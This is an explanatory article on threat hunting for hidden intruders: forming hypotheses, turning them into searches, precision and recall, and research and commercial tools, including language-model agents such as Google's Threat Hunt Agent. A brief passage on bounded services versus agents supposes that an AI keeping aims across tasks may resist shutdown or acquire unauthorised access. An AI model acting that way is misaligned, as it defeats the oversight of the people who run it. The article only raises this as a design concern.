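# Threat hunting without alerts: can the search for hidden intruders be divided into bounded tasks?

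## What threat hunting is and why its division into tasks is disputed

Threat hunting is the search for intruders in an organisation's computer systems who have not set off an alarm. A hunter assumes that a certain kind of intrusion has already happened and looks through the organisation's records for signs of it. Both companies and governments do this, and NIST, the US standards agency, includes a hunting capability in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Practitioners broadly agree on how hunting is done, but they have never quite settled how much of it a machine can do.

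Most of a security team's ordinary work starts with an alert. Computers, networks and user accounts produce records of activity, such as who logged in and which program started. The team collects these records, called telemetry, and software continuously checks them against detection rules, such as "fifty failed logins on one account within a minute". When activity matches a rule or looks abnormal, the software raises an alert, and an analyst examines it and decides whether it is harmless. In the *SANS 2026 SOC Survey* (2026), a poll of such teams by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, frontline staff complained of too many unconnected alerts and too little context to judge them.

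### Searching without an alert

Security software warns of behaviour known to be malicious, and some products also flag what is merely unusual, although Cisco's *Threat Hunting* (2019), a guide from the network-equipment maker, claims that such software does only the former. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password during office hours may match no rule and look like any other employee. Threat hunting is meant to find such intruders. Splunk's *The PEAK Threat Hunting Framework*, from a company that sells software for searching telemetry, defines it as any manual or machine-assisted process for finding incidents that automated detection missed. Hunters hope to shorten dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery.

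Hunting also differs from related jobs because it starts without an alert. In alert investigation, software has flagged something and the analyst has to decide whether it is harmful. Incident response begins once the team believes that an intrusion is real and must contain it; in Splunk's procedure, a hunter who finds likely malicious activity hands it to the response team at once. A penetration test involves friendly attackers instead of a real intruder, and SecurityWeek describes it as a way to learn how an organisation's technology, people and processes would hold up. *Hunt Evil*, a practical guide by the hunting company Sqrrl, compares hunters to police officers on patrol, as opposed to officers answering a call from dispatch. The distinction is not absolute, because the guide allows an alert to suggest a hunt, provided that the analyst then goes beyond what the tool found.

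### The loop and the maturity levels

Carnegie Mellon University's slide deck *Threat Hunting* (2023) points out that the practice is older than its name. Much of the vocabulary comes from Sqrrl, a company founded in 2012 by engineers with roots in the US intelligence community. Sqrrl sold a hunting platform from about 2015 until Amazon Web Services bought the company in early 2018. The ThreatHunting Project's *Sqrrl Archive* preserves the teaching documents that Sqrrl published in those years. David Bianco, the company's chief hunter, shaped many of the ideas in them.

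Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting* (2016) describes a hunt as a loop of four steps. The hunter first forms a hypothesis, an educated guess about what an intruder may be doing. For example, a foreign state may be more likely to target employees who have recently travelled abroad, so the hunter plans to look for signs that someone has tampered with their laptops or misused their accounts, and tests each guess separately. Other hypotheses come from threat reports or the hunter's own experience. Next, the hunter investigates with tools that range from simple counts to software that links each account to the machines it has accessed.

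The third step is to uncover a pattern. In another of Sqrrl's examples, an account is sending out an unusual amount of data, and the links lead back to a break-in through an outside supplier. The hunter records that method of entry and checks which other accounts had dealings with the same supplier. Hunters often name such methods using ATT&CK, the US research organisation MITRE's public catalogue of tactics and techniques that attackers have used in reported intrusions. Finally, the hunter automates the successful search, perhaps as a saved search that runs regularly or as a new detection rule. Then the loop starts again with a new guess.

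Bianco also proposed a scale for judging how well an organisation hunts. The blog post *A Simple Hunting Maturity Model* (Bianco, 2015) described five levels, which Sqrrl later labelled HM0 to HM4.

| Level | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| HM0, initial | Relies on automatic alerts and collects little other telemetry; cannot hunt |
| HM1, minimal | Takes telltale signs from new threat reports and searches past telemetry for them |
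| HM2, procedural | Regularly follows hunting procedures that others have written |
| HM3, innovative | Creates its own procedures, documents them and repeats them often |
| HM4, leading | Turns every successful procedure into automatic detection, which frees its hunters to create new ones |

A typical HM2 procedure is to list the programs that start automatically on every computer, count how many machines each one appears on, and examine the rarest closely. *Hunt Evil* notes that an analyst can do this counting in a spreadsheet. At HM3, analysts accumulate more procedures than they can run on a reasonable schedule. Bianco's remedy is to automate them. *Hunt Evil* sets a target ratio of one to one, meaning that each successful hunt should yield a new rule, an improved rule or at least a newly recorded sign of intrusion.

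Few organisations were near that in the early years. *TTP-Based Hunting*, a 2019 MITRE report by Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, cites a 2017 SANS survey in which 45.1% of organisations hunted ad hoc, without a documented method. Some hunts would also make bad alert rules. Splunk's *Measuring Hunting Success with PEAK* challenges readers to set an alert for every time PowerShell runs. Windows administrators use this command tool all day, and intruders use it too. An occasional search for its misuse may be well worth running, but a permanent alert would go off too often to be tolerable.

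### Can hunting be automated?

The maturity model describes skilled work becoming procedure and then software. But people who promoted the model also insisted that not all of hunting can be automated. Lee and Lee (2016) wrote in *The Who, What, Where, When, Why and How of Effective Threat Hunting* that teams can and should automate the repeatable tasks but will always need analysts with instincts and inquisitive minds. Six months later, in *Generating Hypotheses for Successful Threat Hunting*, Lee and Bianco (2016) made the better-known statement that hunting "cannot be fully automated" and that no product can do it for an analyst. They explained that one of the human's key contributions is the initial idea of what to hunt and how one might find it.

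These positions are consistent so far, because a team can automate each hunt that works and leave people to invent the next one, which is how Bianco's post describes HM4. Sqrrl's white paper reprints much of that post but changes its account of which organisations are not hunting. Bianco had written this of those that wait for alerts, whereas the white paper applies it to those that fail to keep improving their automated approach. The white paper also raises the possibility that automating the hunt is a team's "ultimate goal", and it describes algorithms that would score users for risk and so automate the generation of hypotheses, which Lee and Bianco assigned to people. Yet *Hunt Evil*, also from Sqrrl, puts full automation first in a list of myths. Sqrrl was selling software to human hunters, so it had a commercial reason to praise both the software and the hunters.

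Some of the reasons practitioners give for needing humans in threat hunting are stronger than others. *Scalable Methods for Conducting Cyber Threat Hunt Operations* (2017), a SANS research paper, argues that because humans carry out intrusions, it takes a human to understand them and respond. This does not follow, since spam filters stop many human fraudsters. Splunk gives a better reason, which is that curiosity, imagination and the ability to work out unfamiliar patterns of attack are beyond "today's technology". That claim is about machines at a particular time, and tests can overturn it.

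Bianco has since defined hunting as human-driven. In *Modernizing your threat hunt*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Talos Takes, he said that a fully automated version, even one driven by AI, would simply be a detection platform. If hunting is defined this way, no machine can hunt, however many hidden intruders it finds, and the claim that hunting cannot be automated is true by definition and cannot be tested. Other definitions leave open whether a machine can hunt. Daszczyszak and colleagues defined hunting as the proactive detection and investigation of malicious activity within a network, though they noted that the meaning of the word was still evolving. On the same principle, a hunt is one effort by a person or a machine, guided by a hypothesis, to find an intruder that no alert has revealed. Bianco contributed to the maturity model, the 2016 paper and Splunk's framework, so their agreement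 about the human role is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

In January 2026, Bianco's own team released a set of cooperating AI agents that prepare hunts. Cisco's *Introducing PEAK Threat Hunting Assistant* describes how the agents research a topic, draft and refine hypotheses, find the relevant telemetry and write a step-by-step plan with sample queries, while a person can correct them at any point. He said in the podcast that good planning by hand may take days and that the assistant sometimes finishes in about 15 minutes. That speed doesn't show that the hypotheses are good. But hypotheses are no longer drafted only by people, and what remains of the 2016 claim is that a person should direct the work.

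Part of the dispute arises because "automate" can mean two different things. It can mean writing a detection rule, which repeats one check indefinitely. It can also mean having a machine carry out a hunt on request, in which case the machine has to choose what to check and can stop when the hunt is over. The PowerShell example is an argument against turning every hunt into a permanent rule, but not against having a machine run the hunt once a month and report what it found.

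### Bounded services, agents and the three levels

A bounded service is a system that has a defined task, inputs, resources and end point, and keeps no aim of its own afterwards. For example, a laboratory tests a blood sample, sends the result and closes the file. An agent is an AI system that chooses its own successive actions, using tools, to complete a task. An agent asked to book a train journey might look up connections, find that the first train is full and try a later one. Goal-directed behaviour means choosing actions because they bring about an outcome, and changing them when they no longer would. A driver heading for the station, for instance, turns off when the road ahead is closed. Work is open-ended when it has neither a complete list of steps nor a sign that it is finished, as with looking after a garden.

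One system can fit several of these descriptions. Cisco's assistant consists of agents that Cisco credits with "goal-directed reasoning", but it is also a bounded service, because it takes a topic, delivers two research reports and a hunt plan, and then stops.

The distinction matters in AI safety because a system that keeps an aim from one task to the next may have reason to resist shutdown or acquire unauthorised access. The researcher Eric Drexler has argued that bounded services can supply the capabilities of advanced AI in general. If they can supply strong defence, then defence need not depend on AI systems with lasting aims.

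Whether hunting can be divided into such services may depend on the size of each piece. The smallest piece is a single search of the telemetry to answer one question, such as which programs start automatically on fewer than five computers. A search's recall is the share of the malicious events present that it finds, and its precision is the share of the events it returns that are malicious. If the telemetry holds ten malicious events and a search returns forty events, eight of them malicious, its recall is 80% and its precision is 20%. In real use nobody can calculate recall because, as *Hunt Evil* concedes, a team never knows for certain how many incidents it has yet to find.

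A single hunt usually takes many searches, and the hunter often pivots, which means using something from one search, such as an account name, to choose the next. But Bianco says in the podcast that a hunt covers a limited set of behaviours, in a certain part of the network, over a certain window of time, and Splunk suggests that hunters consider a maximum duration, such as three days. Splunk also treats better defences as the purpose of hunting and new incidents as a by-product, so a hunt that finds no intruder can still produce a new detection rule or a list of missing logs. All this supports the view that hunting can be divided into bounded tasks. A remark by Josh Liburdi in Sqrrl's *Demystifying Threat Hunting Concepts* counts against it. In his experience, a hunt's effectiveness depends mostly on how the hunter chooses to start and how the hunter reacts to new information, and much less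 on the investigating in between. At those points someone still has to decide what the next task is, even if the work has been divided well.

The hunting programme is the continuing series of hunts that an organisation runs, with its records, priorities and staff. *Hunt Evil* includes a sample two-month calendar in which the team spends four weeks on the activities that would do most harm, three on less serious ones and one on predicting attacks. Each entry is a bounded piece of work, but somebody has to keep revising the calendar as attackers change their methods and earlier hunts produce new ideas. NIST tells organisations to "establish and maintain" their hunting capability and to use it as often as they choose, and sets no end date.

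## Forming a hypothesis about a hidden intruder

Without an alert, a hunter has months of telemetry from thousands of machines and no reason to examine one record before another. The hypothesis has to provide a starting point, so it should specify what an intruder may be doing, where, and what traces that activity would leave.

### Where hypotheses come from

Lee and Bianco say every hypothesis starts with an observation, which may be as slight as noticing an event that "just doesn't seem right". They name three sources: intelligence, situational awareness and domain expertise.

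Threat intelligence is information about who attacks whom, and how. Suppose a security company reports that a criminal group has been breaking into hospitals through a certain remote-support program. A hunter at a hospital that uses the program can hypothesize that the group has broken in there too, and look for the traces the report describes.

Situational awareness is knowledge of one's own systems. *Hunt Evil* recommends that hunters know which assets are critical and when administrators plan to make changes. In their conference talk *Go To Hunt, Then Sleep*, Bianco and Lee (2017) invented a manufacturer called Jungle, Inc., which depends on a single product. A rival would want both the product's design and the details of how the factory makes it, and those manufacturing details are in a database of machinery readings. Bianco and Lee therefore hypothesized that a spy would copy data out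 of that database using the factory's own communication protocol, causing unusually large transfers. A hunter would be unlikely to form this hypothesis without knowing where the company stores its manufacturing details.

Domain expertise is the hunter's own experience. Someone who has investigated several break-ins knows that an intruder who reaches a new computer often has to find out where they are, and tends to use commands already installed there. Bianco and Lee based a hypothesis about sudden bursts of such commands on this knowledge.

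Hypotheses often combine these sources. Infosec Institute's *Threat Hunting Methodologies* recommends combining them, partly because each hunter's expertise has limits and biases. A hunter who has spent ten years on email fraud, for example, may be too quick to suspect it. An earlier hunt, a past incident or an exercise with friendly attackers can also prompt a hunt. Intel 471's *How AI Can and Can't Help in Threat Hunting* lists all of these as triggers in TaHiTI, a published hunting method that the company's hunters prefer.

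### Making a worry testable

Splunk's PEAK framework distinguishes three kinds of hunt. In a hypothesis-driven hunt, the hunter supposes that a particular activity is happening and looks for it. In a baseline hunt, the hunter works out what is normal for a group of systems and examines whatever departs from it. In a model-assisted hunt, the hunter uses a machine-learning model to pick out the records worth examining. Bianco and Lee's talk included an early example, in which a model learns to tell ordinary web traffic from the traffic an intruder uses to control an infected computer. Even this depended on the hypothesis that some of the intruder's traffic differs enough for a model to learn to recognize it. A baseline hunt likewise rests on the assumption that the intruder will look unusual.

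In *Hypothesis-Driven Hunting with the PEAK Framework*, Bianco shows how to turn a topic into a hypothesis, using data theft as his example. Nobody can look for every kind of data theft, so he narrows the topic to theft by DNS tunnelling, which hides data inside the lookups that computers make to find the addresses of websites. That may still be too broad for a large organisation, so he narrows it again to financial data.

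He then fills in a template called ABLE:

- **Actor:** who the intruder might be. The hunter can leave this blank, as Bianco does here, because many kinds of criminal want financial data.
- **Behaviour:** what the intruder is doing, limited to one or two steps of an attack.
- **Location:** the part of the network where the behaviour should appear, in this case the finance department's desktops and servers.
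- **Evidence:** which telemetry to consult and what the behaviour would look like in it. Here the hunter needs logs of DNS lookups and looks for unusually large or frequent ones.

The template is useful mainly because it exposes assumptions. Bianco's hypothesis mentions financial data, and he infers from this that the hunt should cover the finance department. If the company also keeps copies of its accounts on a backup server elsewhere, the hunt will miss a thief who goes there. Once the location is written down, a colleague can point out that it leaves out the backup server.

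### An example: the stolen administrator account

A threat hunter at a hypothetical company with 4,000 computers and no alerts is worried that someone may have stolen an administrator's password. An intruder with that password can do a great deal with the tools that administrators use every day. Most respondents to the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of threat hunters said they see state-backed attackers using tools already on the victim's systems (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half of threat hunters say bad data is their biggest problem*).

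To turn this worry into something they can look up, the hunter has to think about what an intruder would do with the password. The intruder might use scheduled tasks, which are instructions to Windows to run a program at a set time or whenever the computer starts. Administrators can create these tasks on other computers across the network, and many do so for backups and updates. An intruder could do the same to start a malicious program on a server and have it start again after every reboot. The hunter's hypothesis is then that an intruder is using a stolen administrator account to create scheduled tasks remotely on servers.

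| Part of the template | The company's hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone who has obtained an administrator's password; no particular group |
| Behaviour | Creating scheduled tasks from another computer |
| Location | The company's servers |
| Evidence | Records of new tasks, and login records that show which account connected and from where |

The hunter should also decide in advance what would count against the hypothesis. A remotely created task proves little by itself, because administrators create them too. It is probably innocent if it matches a planned change, if the account's owner confirms creating it, or if the company's maintenance software put the same task on every server. If every remotely created task in the chosen period has such an explanation, and the servers recorded new tasks throughout, the evidence goes against the hypothesis. The recording matters because a server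 that keeps no record of new tasks will look clean whether or not an intruder has been there.

Such a result would leave much of the original worry unresolved. An intruder with the password could log in to the servers directly, read the directors' email or wait. Narrowing gives the company a question it can answer, but the hunt leaves out nearly everything else the intruder might be doing. The company needs other hypotheses to cover the rest.

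### Listing every possibility

A hypothesis is only a sentence or two that fills in a template, so writing one seems well suited to a bounded service. The simplest service would go through a list. Bianco and Lee recommend that a team identify its most important assets, work out which attackers are likely to want them, and look up related techniques in ATT&CK. The team then sorts the techniques by phase of attack and ranks those in each phase by potential impact and by how much of an attacker's activity they cover. *Hunt Evil* suggests starting near the end of an attack, when the intruder is about to succeed, and leaving out techniques that automatic detection already catches. Google's hunting product also starts from a list, which is a menu of threats.

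A more exhaustive version would pair every ATT&CK technique with every valuable system. A program could produce this list in seconds, and the job would have a clear end. But ATT&CK has more than 200 techniques for company networks, so a company with 50 valuable systems would get over 10,000 pairs. Many would make no sense, such as a Windows technique on a Linux server. If one in ten made sense and each hunt took three days, a single hunter would need about 12 years to finish. The list also treats techniques one at a time, whereas the hypothesis about scheduled tasks combines using a stolen account with creating a task. With 200 techniques, there are nearly 20,000 combinations of two for each system.

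So the ranking matters far more than the list. A program could propose scores for how likely and how damaging each pair is, and it can sort the pairs once it has those scores. The quality of the scores depends on facts about the business, such as which server's failure would stop production.

### Having a language model draft hypotheses

Language models can speed up forming a hypothesis by starting from what attackers have recently done instead of everything they might do. Rapid7, a security company, makes the case for this in *AI Automated Threat Hunting Turns Threat Intelligence into Executable Hunt Plans*. A single threat report may cover 40 to 50 techniques, and an analyst can spend much of a working week turning it into searches by hand. Rapid7 uses a language model to extract the techniques, match them to ATT&CK and write the queries in minutes.

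HEARTH is a free alternative, a shared library of more than 130 hunting hypotheses in PEAK's format. According to Starlog, a contributor pastes in a link to a threat report, and a model drafts a hypothesis and submits it as a proposed addition to the library. Lauren Proehl, who co-founded the group behind HEARTH, presents a similar method in a talk, *Fast-track Reports into Ready-Made Hypotheses with AI*. Like Cisco's hunt-planning assistant, these tools are bounded services.

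The quality of the drafts is harder to judge. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Effectiveness of AI in CTI-Driven Threat Hunting*, a study for the SANS Technology Institute, West (2026) gave ten recent threat reports to three commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. West measured how accurately the models extracted indicators of compromise, which are signs of an intrusion such as the address of an attacker's server. West also had the models write hunting queries in two query languages and checked the queries in Microsoft's and CrowdStrike's search products. Hunters extract indicators before they form a hypothesis and write queries after. A model could do both tasks perfectly and still fail to identify which of the ten reports mattered to a particular company.

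Other tests have found errors in the extraction itself. In *Trust But Verify*, another SANS paper, Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o converted 200 indicators into a standard format. Every output followed the format, but both models often dropped or garbled file hashes, the long strings that identify a particular file. These mistakes are serious, but an ordinary program can easily catch them by comparing each hash with the original. *Large Language Models are unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) criticised earlier papers, including one that reported 89% accuracy at extracting indicators, for not using real threat reports. It tested three models on 350 reports and found them unreliable and inconsistent on full-length ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models probably do better at this task.

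A model that gets better at reading threat reports may still be poor at choosing which hypotheses to pursue. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft, tests agents on the longer job of studying threat reports, running queries and developing detection rules. But here too, the task is to turn reports into rules, not to decide what a given company should worry about. Researchers could test that decision by planting several different intrusions in a company's telemetry and counting how many of a model's top ten hypotheses would lead to one.

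One of Intel 471's threat hunters warns that a chatbot used to refine a hypothesis may endorse a flawed one and so strengthen the user's confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports an existing belief. Asking the model for the best objections to a hypothesis, or for three competing explanations of the same evidence, may therefore be safer than asking whether the hypothesis is good.

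### What the lists leave out

A list drawn from ATT&CK will not contain a method that nobody has reported yet. In his foreword to *Hunt Evil*, Richard Bejtlich argues that people have the advantage in finding such methods. Skilled intruders can buy the same defensive products as their victims and test their methods against them in advance, but they cannot test against a creative hunter. This is a good argument for keeping hypotheses unpredictable and private, but a weaker one for having people write them. A language model can also suggest behaviour that is missing from ATT&CK, and an intruder who has the same model still doesn't know what information about its systems a company has given the model.

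Facts that the company has never written down are a harder problem. In the running example, perhaps one administrator creates a task by hand at the end of every quarter because the accounting software is unreliable, or a former supplier still has a working account that everyone forgot to list. The administrator's harmless habit can look like an attack, and an intruder could get in through the supplier's account. Neither appears in a threat report or an inventory, so a model that reads only documents will miss both. Daszczyszak and colleagues tell hunt teams to work with the people who run each system to learn what harmless activity looks like there. A bounded service could do some of this by sending system owners a questionnaire before each hunt, but people tend to leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and the questionnaire's designer can only ask about things they have thought of.

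### Common faults

Some hypotheses are too broad to disprove. For example, no search result could count against "Someone may have stolen an administrator's password". A team can search for a week, find nothing and still not know whether it happened. A team can catch this problem by asking the hunter, before the first search, to describe a result that would change their mind.

Teams choose other hypotheses because the data is handy. Half of the respondents to the 2026 SANS survey named the quality or quantity of their data as the main barrier to hunting. Pogorelec reports that they complained most often of gaps in cloud logs and in records of user accounts, and that a third found cloud systems the hardest place to hunt. A team that hunts only where its logs are good will keep searching the same systems. Lee and Bianco may encourage this by requiring that a hypothesis concern something the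 hunter has a chance of finding in the available data. It seems better to write the hypothesis first and check the data afterwards. If the servers do not record new scheduled tasks, the company cannot test its hypothesis yet, but it has learned which records to switch on.

A shortage of staff has a similar effect. Only 37% of the hunting programmes in the survey follow a formally defined method, and slightly more than that hunt ad hoc. Josh Lemon, who wrote the survey, thinks staffing is the likely reason, because a short-handed team runs whatever hunt its free analyst can manage that week. A machine that drafts hypotheses could help here even if its drafts were only average, because it could offer the analyst options that don't depend on what that analyst knows.

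Drafting hypotheses from reports may also worsen the tendency to hunt only for attackers' old methods. In an earlier survey, SANS (2025) found that 76% of organisations use security companies' blogs and papers as a priority source of intelligence. Those reports describe intrusions already caught, often months earlier, and intruders can read them too. Old methods still deserve some attention, because many attackers keep using them for as long as they work. But once a company has turned a published method into a detection rule, another hunt for it adds little, and the time is better spent on something the company has never looked for.

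## Turning the hypothesis into searches

To test the hypothesis about scheduled tasks, the hunter at the company with 4,000 computers has to check that the right telemetry exists, write a search, and separate anything suspicious from the tasks that administrators create every day. Researchers had automated parts of this work before today's language models, and Google now offers an agent that does all of it. The main danger is that a faulty search often returns nothing, which the hunter can mistake for evidence that there is no intruder.

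### Checking the telemetry

Windows records new scheduled tasks in its security log only if an administrator turns this on, and the company may have done so on only some servers. If the company deletes these records after 90 days, searching them won't find a task that an intruder created four months ago, even if the task still runs every night. The hunter could instead list the tasks now on each server, but would miss any that the intruder has deleted.

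Even when records exist, they may lack the details a search needs. Gao, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Efficient Cyber Threat Hunting With Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested a hunting system on records from a 2018 exercise by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They left out two of the six sets because one was missing from the public release and the other lacked key details such as file names. DARPA had gathered these records for research on attacks, so an ordinary company's logs probably have more gaps.

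A simple program can do most of this check. It can count the days on which each server sent any record of a new task, and give the hunter a list of the servers that sent none.

### Writing the search

The record of a new scheduled task shows which account created it, and the login records show whether that account had connected from another computer. Windows gives each login session a number and includes it in both kinds of record, so a search can match them. The hunter could then search for every task that was created on a server over the network in the past 90 days and that starts a program stored outside the usual program folders. The last condition is a guess that an intruder would find it easier to put a malicious program in a temporary folder than among the installed software.

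The hunter has to write all this in the query language of whichever product holds the telemetry, using that product's exact table and field names. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025) calls this translation a major bottleneck, because the tables are large and their structure keeps changing. Language models can help. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) cites documentation from Elastic, Google and Microsoft for features that turn a plain-English request into a query. *SynRAG* (2025) describes a system that generates queries for several products from one description of a search, so analysts don't have to learn each product's language.

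In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026), general-purpose models wrote poor queries without help. The best model scored 0.149 out of 1 for how closely the wording of its queries matched reference queries, although differently worded queries can return the same records. When the researchers supplied the rules of the query language and relevant examples, 88% of the queries ran without changes, though a query that runs may still search for the wrong thing.

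Finding the right table seems to be easier for models. In the benchmark by Chakraborty and colleagues, where agents turn threat reports into detection rules, even the weaker models mostly identified the correct telemetry sources. One of its easy tasks, which resembles the company's problem, is to detect scheduled tasks created with a particular Linux command. The correct answer needs one table and two fields.

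### Separating the intruder's tasks from everyone else's

Suppose that the servers recorded 100,000 new tasks in the 90 days, that the intruder created 20 of them, and that the search returns 90% of the intruder's tasks and only 1% of the innocent ones. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Because almost all the tasks are innocent, the search returns about 1,000 innocent tasks along with 18 malicious ones, a precision of about 1.8%. Examining them all at two minutes each would take about 34 hours.

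Precision is so low because the intruder's tasks are so rare. Improving recall would barely change it, since a search that returned all 20 malicious events along with the same 1,000 innocent ones would still have a precision of 2%. To raise it, the hunter has to filter out innocent events, which means finding out what normal activity looks like.

Grouping the results by account shows that most come from a few accounts that the company's software-deployment system uses. The system unpacks installers in temporary folders and creates tasks to run them, so it constantly matches the search. If the hunter excludes these accounts, 66 events remain, 16 of them malicious. Precision rises to about 24%, and examining the results takes a little over two hours. But the exclusion also hides two of the intruder's tasks, which the intruder happened to create with one of the excluded accounts.

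| Search | Malicious events returned | Innocent events returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 18 | about 1,000 | about 1.8% | 90% |
| Without deployment accounts | 16 | 50 | about 24% | 80% |
| The same, if the intruder uses only a deployment account | 0 | 50 | 0% | 0% |

Losing two events can matter, even though the hunter needs to recognise only one of the 20 to discover the intruder. One intruder's events tend to resemble each other, so a filter that hides one may hide them all. If the intruder uses only a stolen deployment account, the filtered search returns 50 innocent events, and the hunter checks them and wrongly concludes that the servers are clean. Deployment accounts are also an attractive target because they can install programs on every server without arousing suspicion.

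A narrower exclusion is safer. The hunter could ignore a deployment account only when it connects from the deployment server and installs a package the company has approved. The hunter could also search the excluded events separately, grouping them by the program each task starts. The deployment system installs the same package on many servers, so its roughly 950 legitimate events might fall into a dozen large groups, and a program that appeared on only two servers would stand out.

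The hunter then checks the 66 remaining events for innocent explanations and inspects the program that each task starts. Software can compare events with the calendar of planned changes and message the account's owner, but deciding whether the owner's explanation is believable is harder to automate.

Sahay, Eapen and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting*, built an automated version of this process for network traffic. One model scores how unusual the traffic is, a second makes an initial decision about it, and only high-priority traffic goes to ChatGPT for analysis, which limits the computing load and the risk of invented findings. Splunk queries then check the result, and an analyst makes the final decision. The first model learns what is normal from an early period of harmless traffic. Researchers who created the data can be sure this period is harmless, but a company that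 suspects a hidden intruder cannot. If the intruder was already active then, the model may learn to treat the intrusion as normal.

### Turning a threat report into a search

Two research systems, Poirot and ThreatRaptor, automate much of this step. Both start from a written account of an attack and search for that attack in an operating system's records of programs, files and network connections.

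*Poirot* (Milajerdi and Gjomemo, 2019) represents both the attack and the records as graphs. Each point in a graph is something like a program, a file or a network connection, and each line between points is an action, such as a program writing to a file. The graph of the records can have millions of points, while the graph of the attack usually has between 10 and 40. Poirot searches the records graph for the part that best matches the attack graph. For the DeputyDog malware, the attack graph shows a program that writes a file to a data folder, adds a setting so that it starts with Windows, and connects to an outside address.

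Poirot accepts inexact matches. For example, a report may describe a browser writing a file when, in the records, the browser started a second program that wrote it. Such a chain gets full score if every program in it descends from one compromised program, so an intruder gains little by adding extra steps. The score is lower if the intruder would have to compromise several unrelated programs. Poirot scores each match between 0 and 1 and reports any that scores above one third.

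Poirot found all ten attacks taken from the DARPA exercise, in anywhere from a fraction of a second to about 21 minutes. It also detected samples of seven real malware families. On more than seven months of attack-free records, the highest-scoring false match reached only 0.16. Milajerdi and Gjomemo compared Poirot with three existing tools that look for each sign of an attack separately. For three of the seven families, those tools matched none of the signs from the threat report, for reasons such as changes to the malware and random file names.

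These results are impressive for a search that starts from a good description. But people refined the attack graphs by hand, which the researchers considered an important part of the method. In the DARPA exercise, the researchers drew the graphs from the same written threat descriptions that the friendly attackers had used. The researchers also checked their threshold on the same data they used for the reported results, although any value from 0.17 to 0.54 would have separated the attacks from the harmless records.

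Gao and colleagues built ThreatRaptor, a system that draws the graph automatically. It reads a threat report, picks out the files, programs and network addresses it names, and uses the verbs between them to work out which acted on which, and how. File names are full of dots and slashes, which confuse software that splits text into sentences, so ThreatRaptor temporarily replaces each one with the word "something". If a report describes an attacker using an archiving program to read the password file, ThreatRaptor extracts the program, the file and the action "read". It then writes a query that searches for all such actions in the right order, which an analyst can edit before running. ThreatRaptor took 0.52 seconds on average to turn text into a query.

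The researchers tested ThreatRaptor on 18 attacks, 15 from the DARPA exercise and three of their own. It returned 1,425 of the 1,473 malicious events and no benign ones, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 96.7%. But two large attacks account for about two-thirds of those events. When each attack is weighted equally, recall averages about 80%, and for two attacks ThreatRaptor returned nothing. The input was also unusually good, because the text described the same attacks that were in the records. A hunter normally has a report about an attack on someone else, which may have involved different file names and addresses.

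Language models have since taken over much of this work. Chakraborty and colleagues list several systems that use them to write detection rules, including LLMCloudHunter, which extracted calls to cloud services from threat reports with 92% precision. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) presents a language model specialised for threat hunting and writing detection rules. In *SherAgent* (2026), a language model traces attacks backwards by repeatedly querying the records and filtering the results. ThreatRaptor wrote its query before seeing any results and left revisions to the analyst, whereas an agent can read the results and try again. This makes the agent more capable but harder to predict.

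### Google's Threat Hunt Agent

Google has packaged a whole hunt as a bounded service, in the form of an agent it announced in April 2026. CRN's *5 Big Google Cloud Security And Wiz Announcements At Next 2026* (2026) reported that the agent would hunt for previously unknown attack patterns. SecurityBrief reported that it would later be generally available to all customers of Google's security operations product. According to Google Cloud's *release notes* (2026), a public preview opened on 3 August, only for customers with the Enterprise Plus licence.

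Google Cloud's *Threat Hunt agent overview* describes how to set up a hunt. The user first chooses one of five kinds of threat: an attacker group, a campaign, a malware family, a legitimate tool that intruders abuse, or an ATT&CK technique. The user then picks a specific name or identifier. The preview therefore starts from threats that someone has already catalogued, which is narrower than the announcement suggested. The hunt covers the past seven days by default, but the user can choose another window of up to 30 days.

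The agent then works alone. It writes a plan, breaks it into "atomic questions" that it can check individually, turns them into queries, runs them and filters out routine activity. The results go into a case file with one of three verdicts: "Substantial Evidence", "Evidence Found" or "Threat Not Found". A hunt usually takes 60 to 90 minutes. Afterwards a person can open each step to read the question, the exact query, the number of relevant events and the evidence.

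Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, found that defensive agents often need human approval to act. Google's agent runs without approval from the start of a hunt to the verdict. That is easier to accept for a system that reads telemetry and writes up a case than for one that can lock accounts or disconnect servers.

As of August 2026, the preview allows two hunts at a time and five a day, and Google Cloud says it may change this quota. Since July, Google Cloud has charged usage tokens for generally available security agents but not for preview ones, so the cost of a hunt is likely to change when the preview ends.

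The limits affect what the agent can find. If the intruder created the tasks 45 days ago, even the longest window would miss the records of their creation. A company could hunt for every ATT&CK technique in turn, but at five a day it would need at least 40 days to cover the 200 or more techniques. Because each hunt would look back 30 days, at least ten days of activity would go unsearched between one hunt for a technique and the next.

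The hunter also can't enter the company's full hypothesis into the agent. The start form lets the hunter select the technique for scheduled tasks, but it has no field for explaining that the concern is administrator accounts on servers, or that one administrator creates a task by hand every quarter. The agent has to separate the deployment system's tasks from the intruder's without those details. Google's overview doesn't report precision or recall, so a customer would have to test the agent on planted attacks.

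### When a search fails silently

ThreatRaptor's two blank results came from searches that ran normally over records containing the attack. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the system's misses to ambiguous wording in the reports. In one report, a program "runs" itself, which an operating system can record either as a program executing a file or as one program starting another. ThreatRaptor searched for a program executing a file, but the records showed one program starting another, so it missed 37 of the attack's 76 events.

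ThreatRaptor also has a slower mode that accepts near matches. For both attacks where the exact search had returned nothing, this mode found every malicious event, taking about one minute for one attack and 12 minutes for the other. But an analyst would have had reason to try it only after suspecting that the empty result was wrong.

A wrong field name can have the same effect. Some query languages reject a name that does not exist, but others treat the field as empty in every record, so the search runs but matches nothing. A search that has worked for months can also stop working. Security products use small programs called parsers to translate each vendor's logs into common fields, and these parsers change. Google Cloud announced updates to parsers for dozens of products in a single notice in July. If an update moved account names to another field, a saved search that relied on the old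 field would miss every new event.

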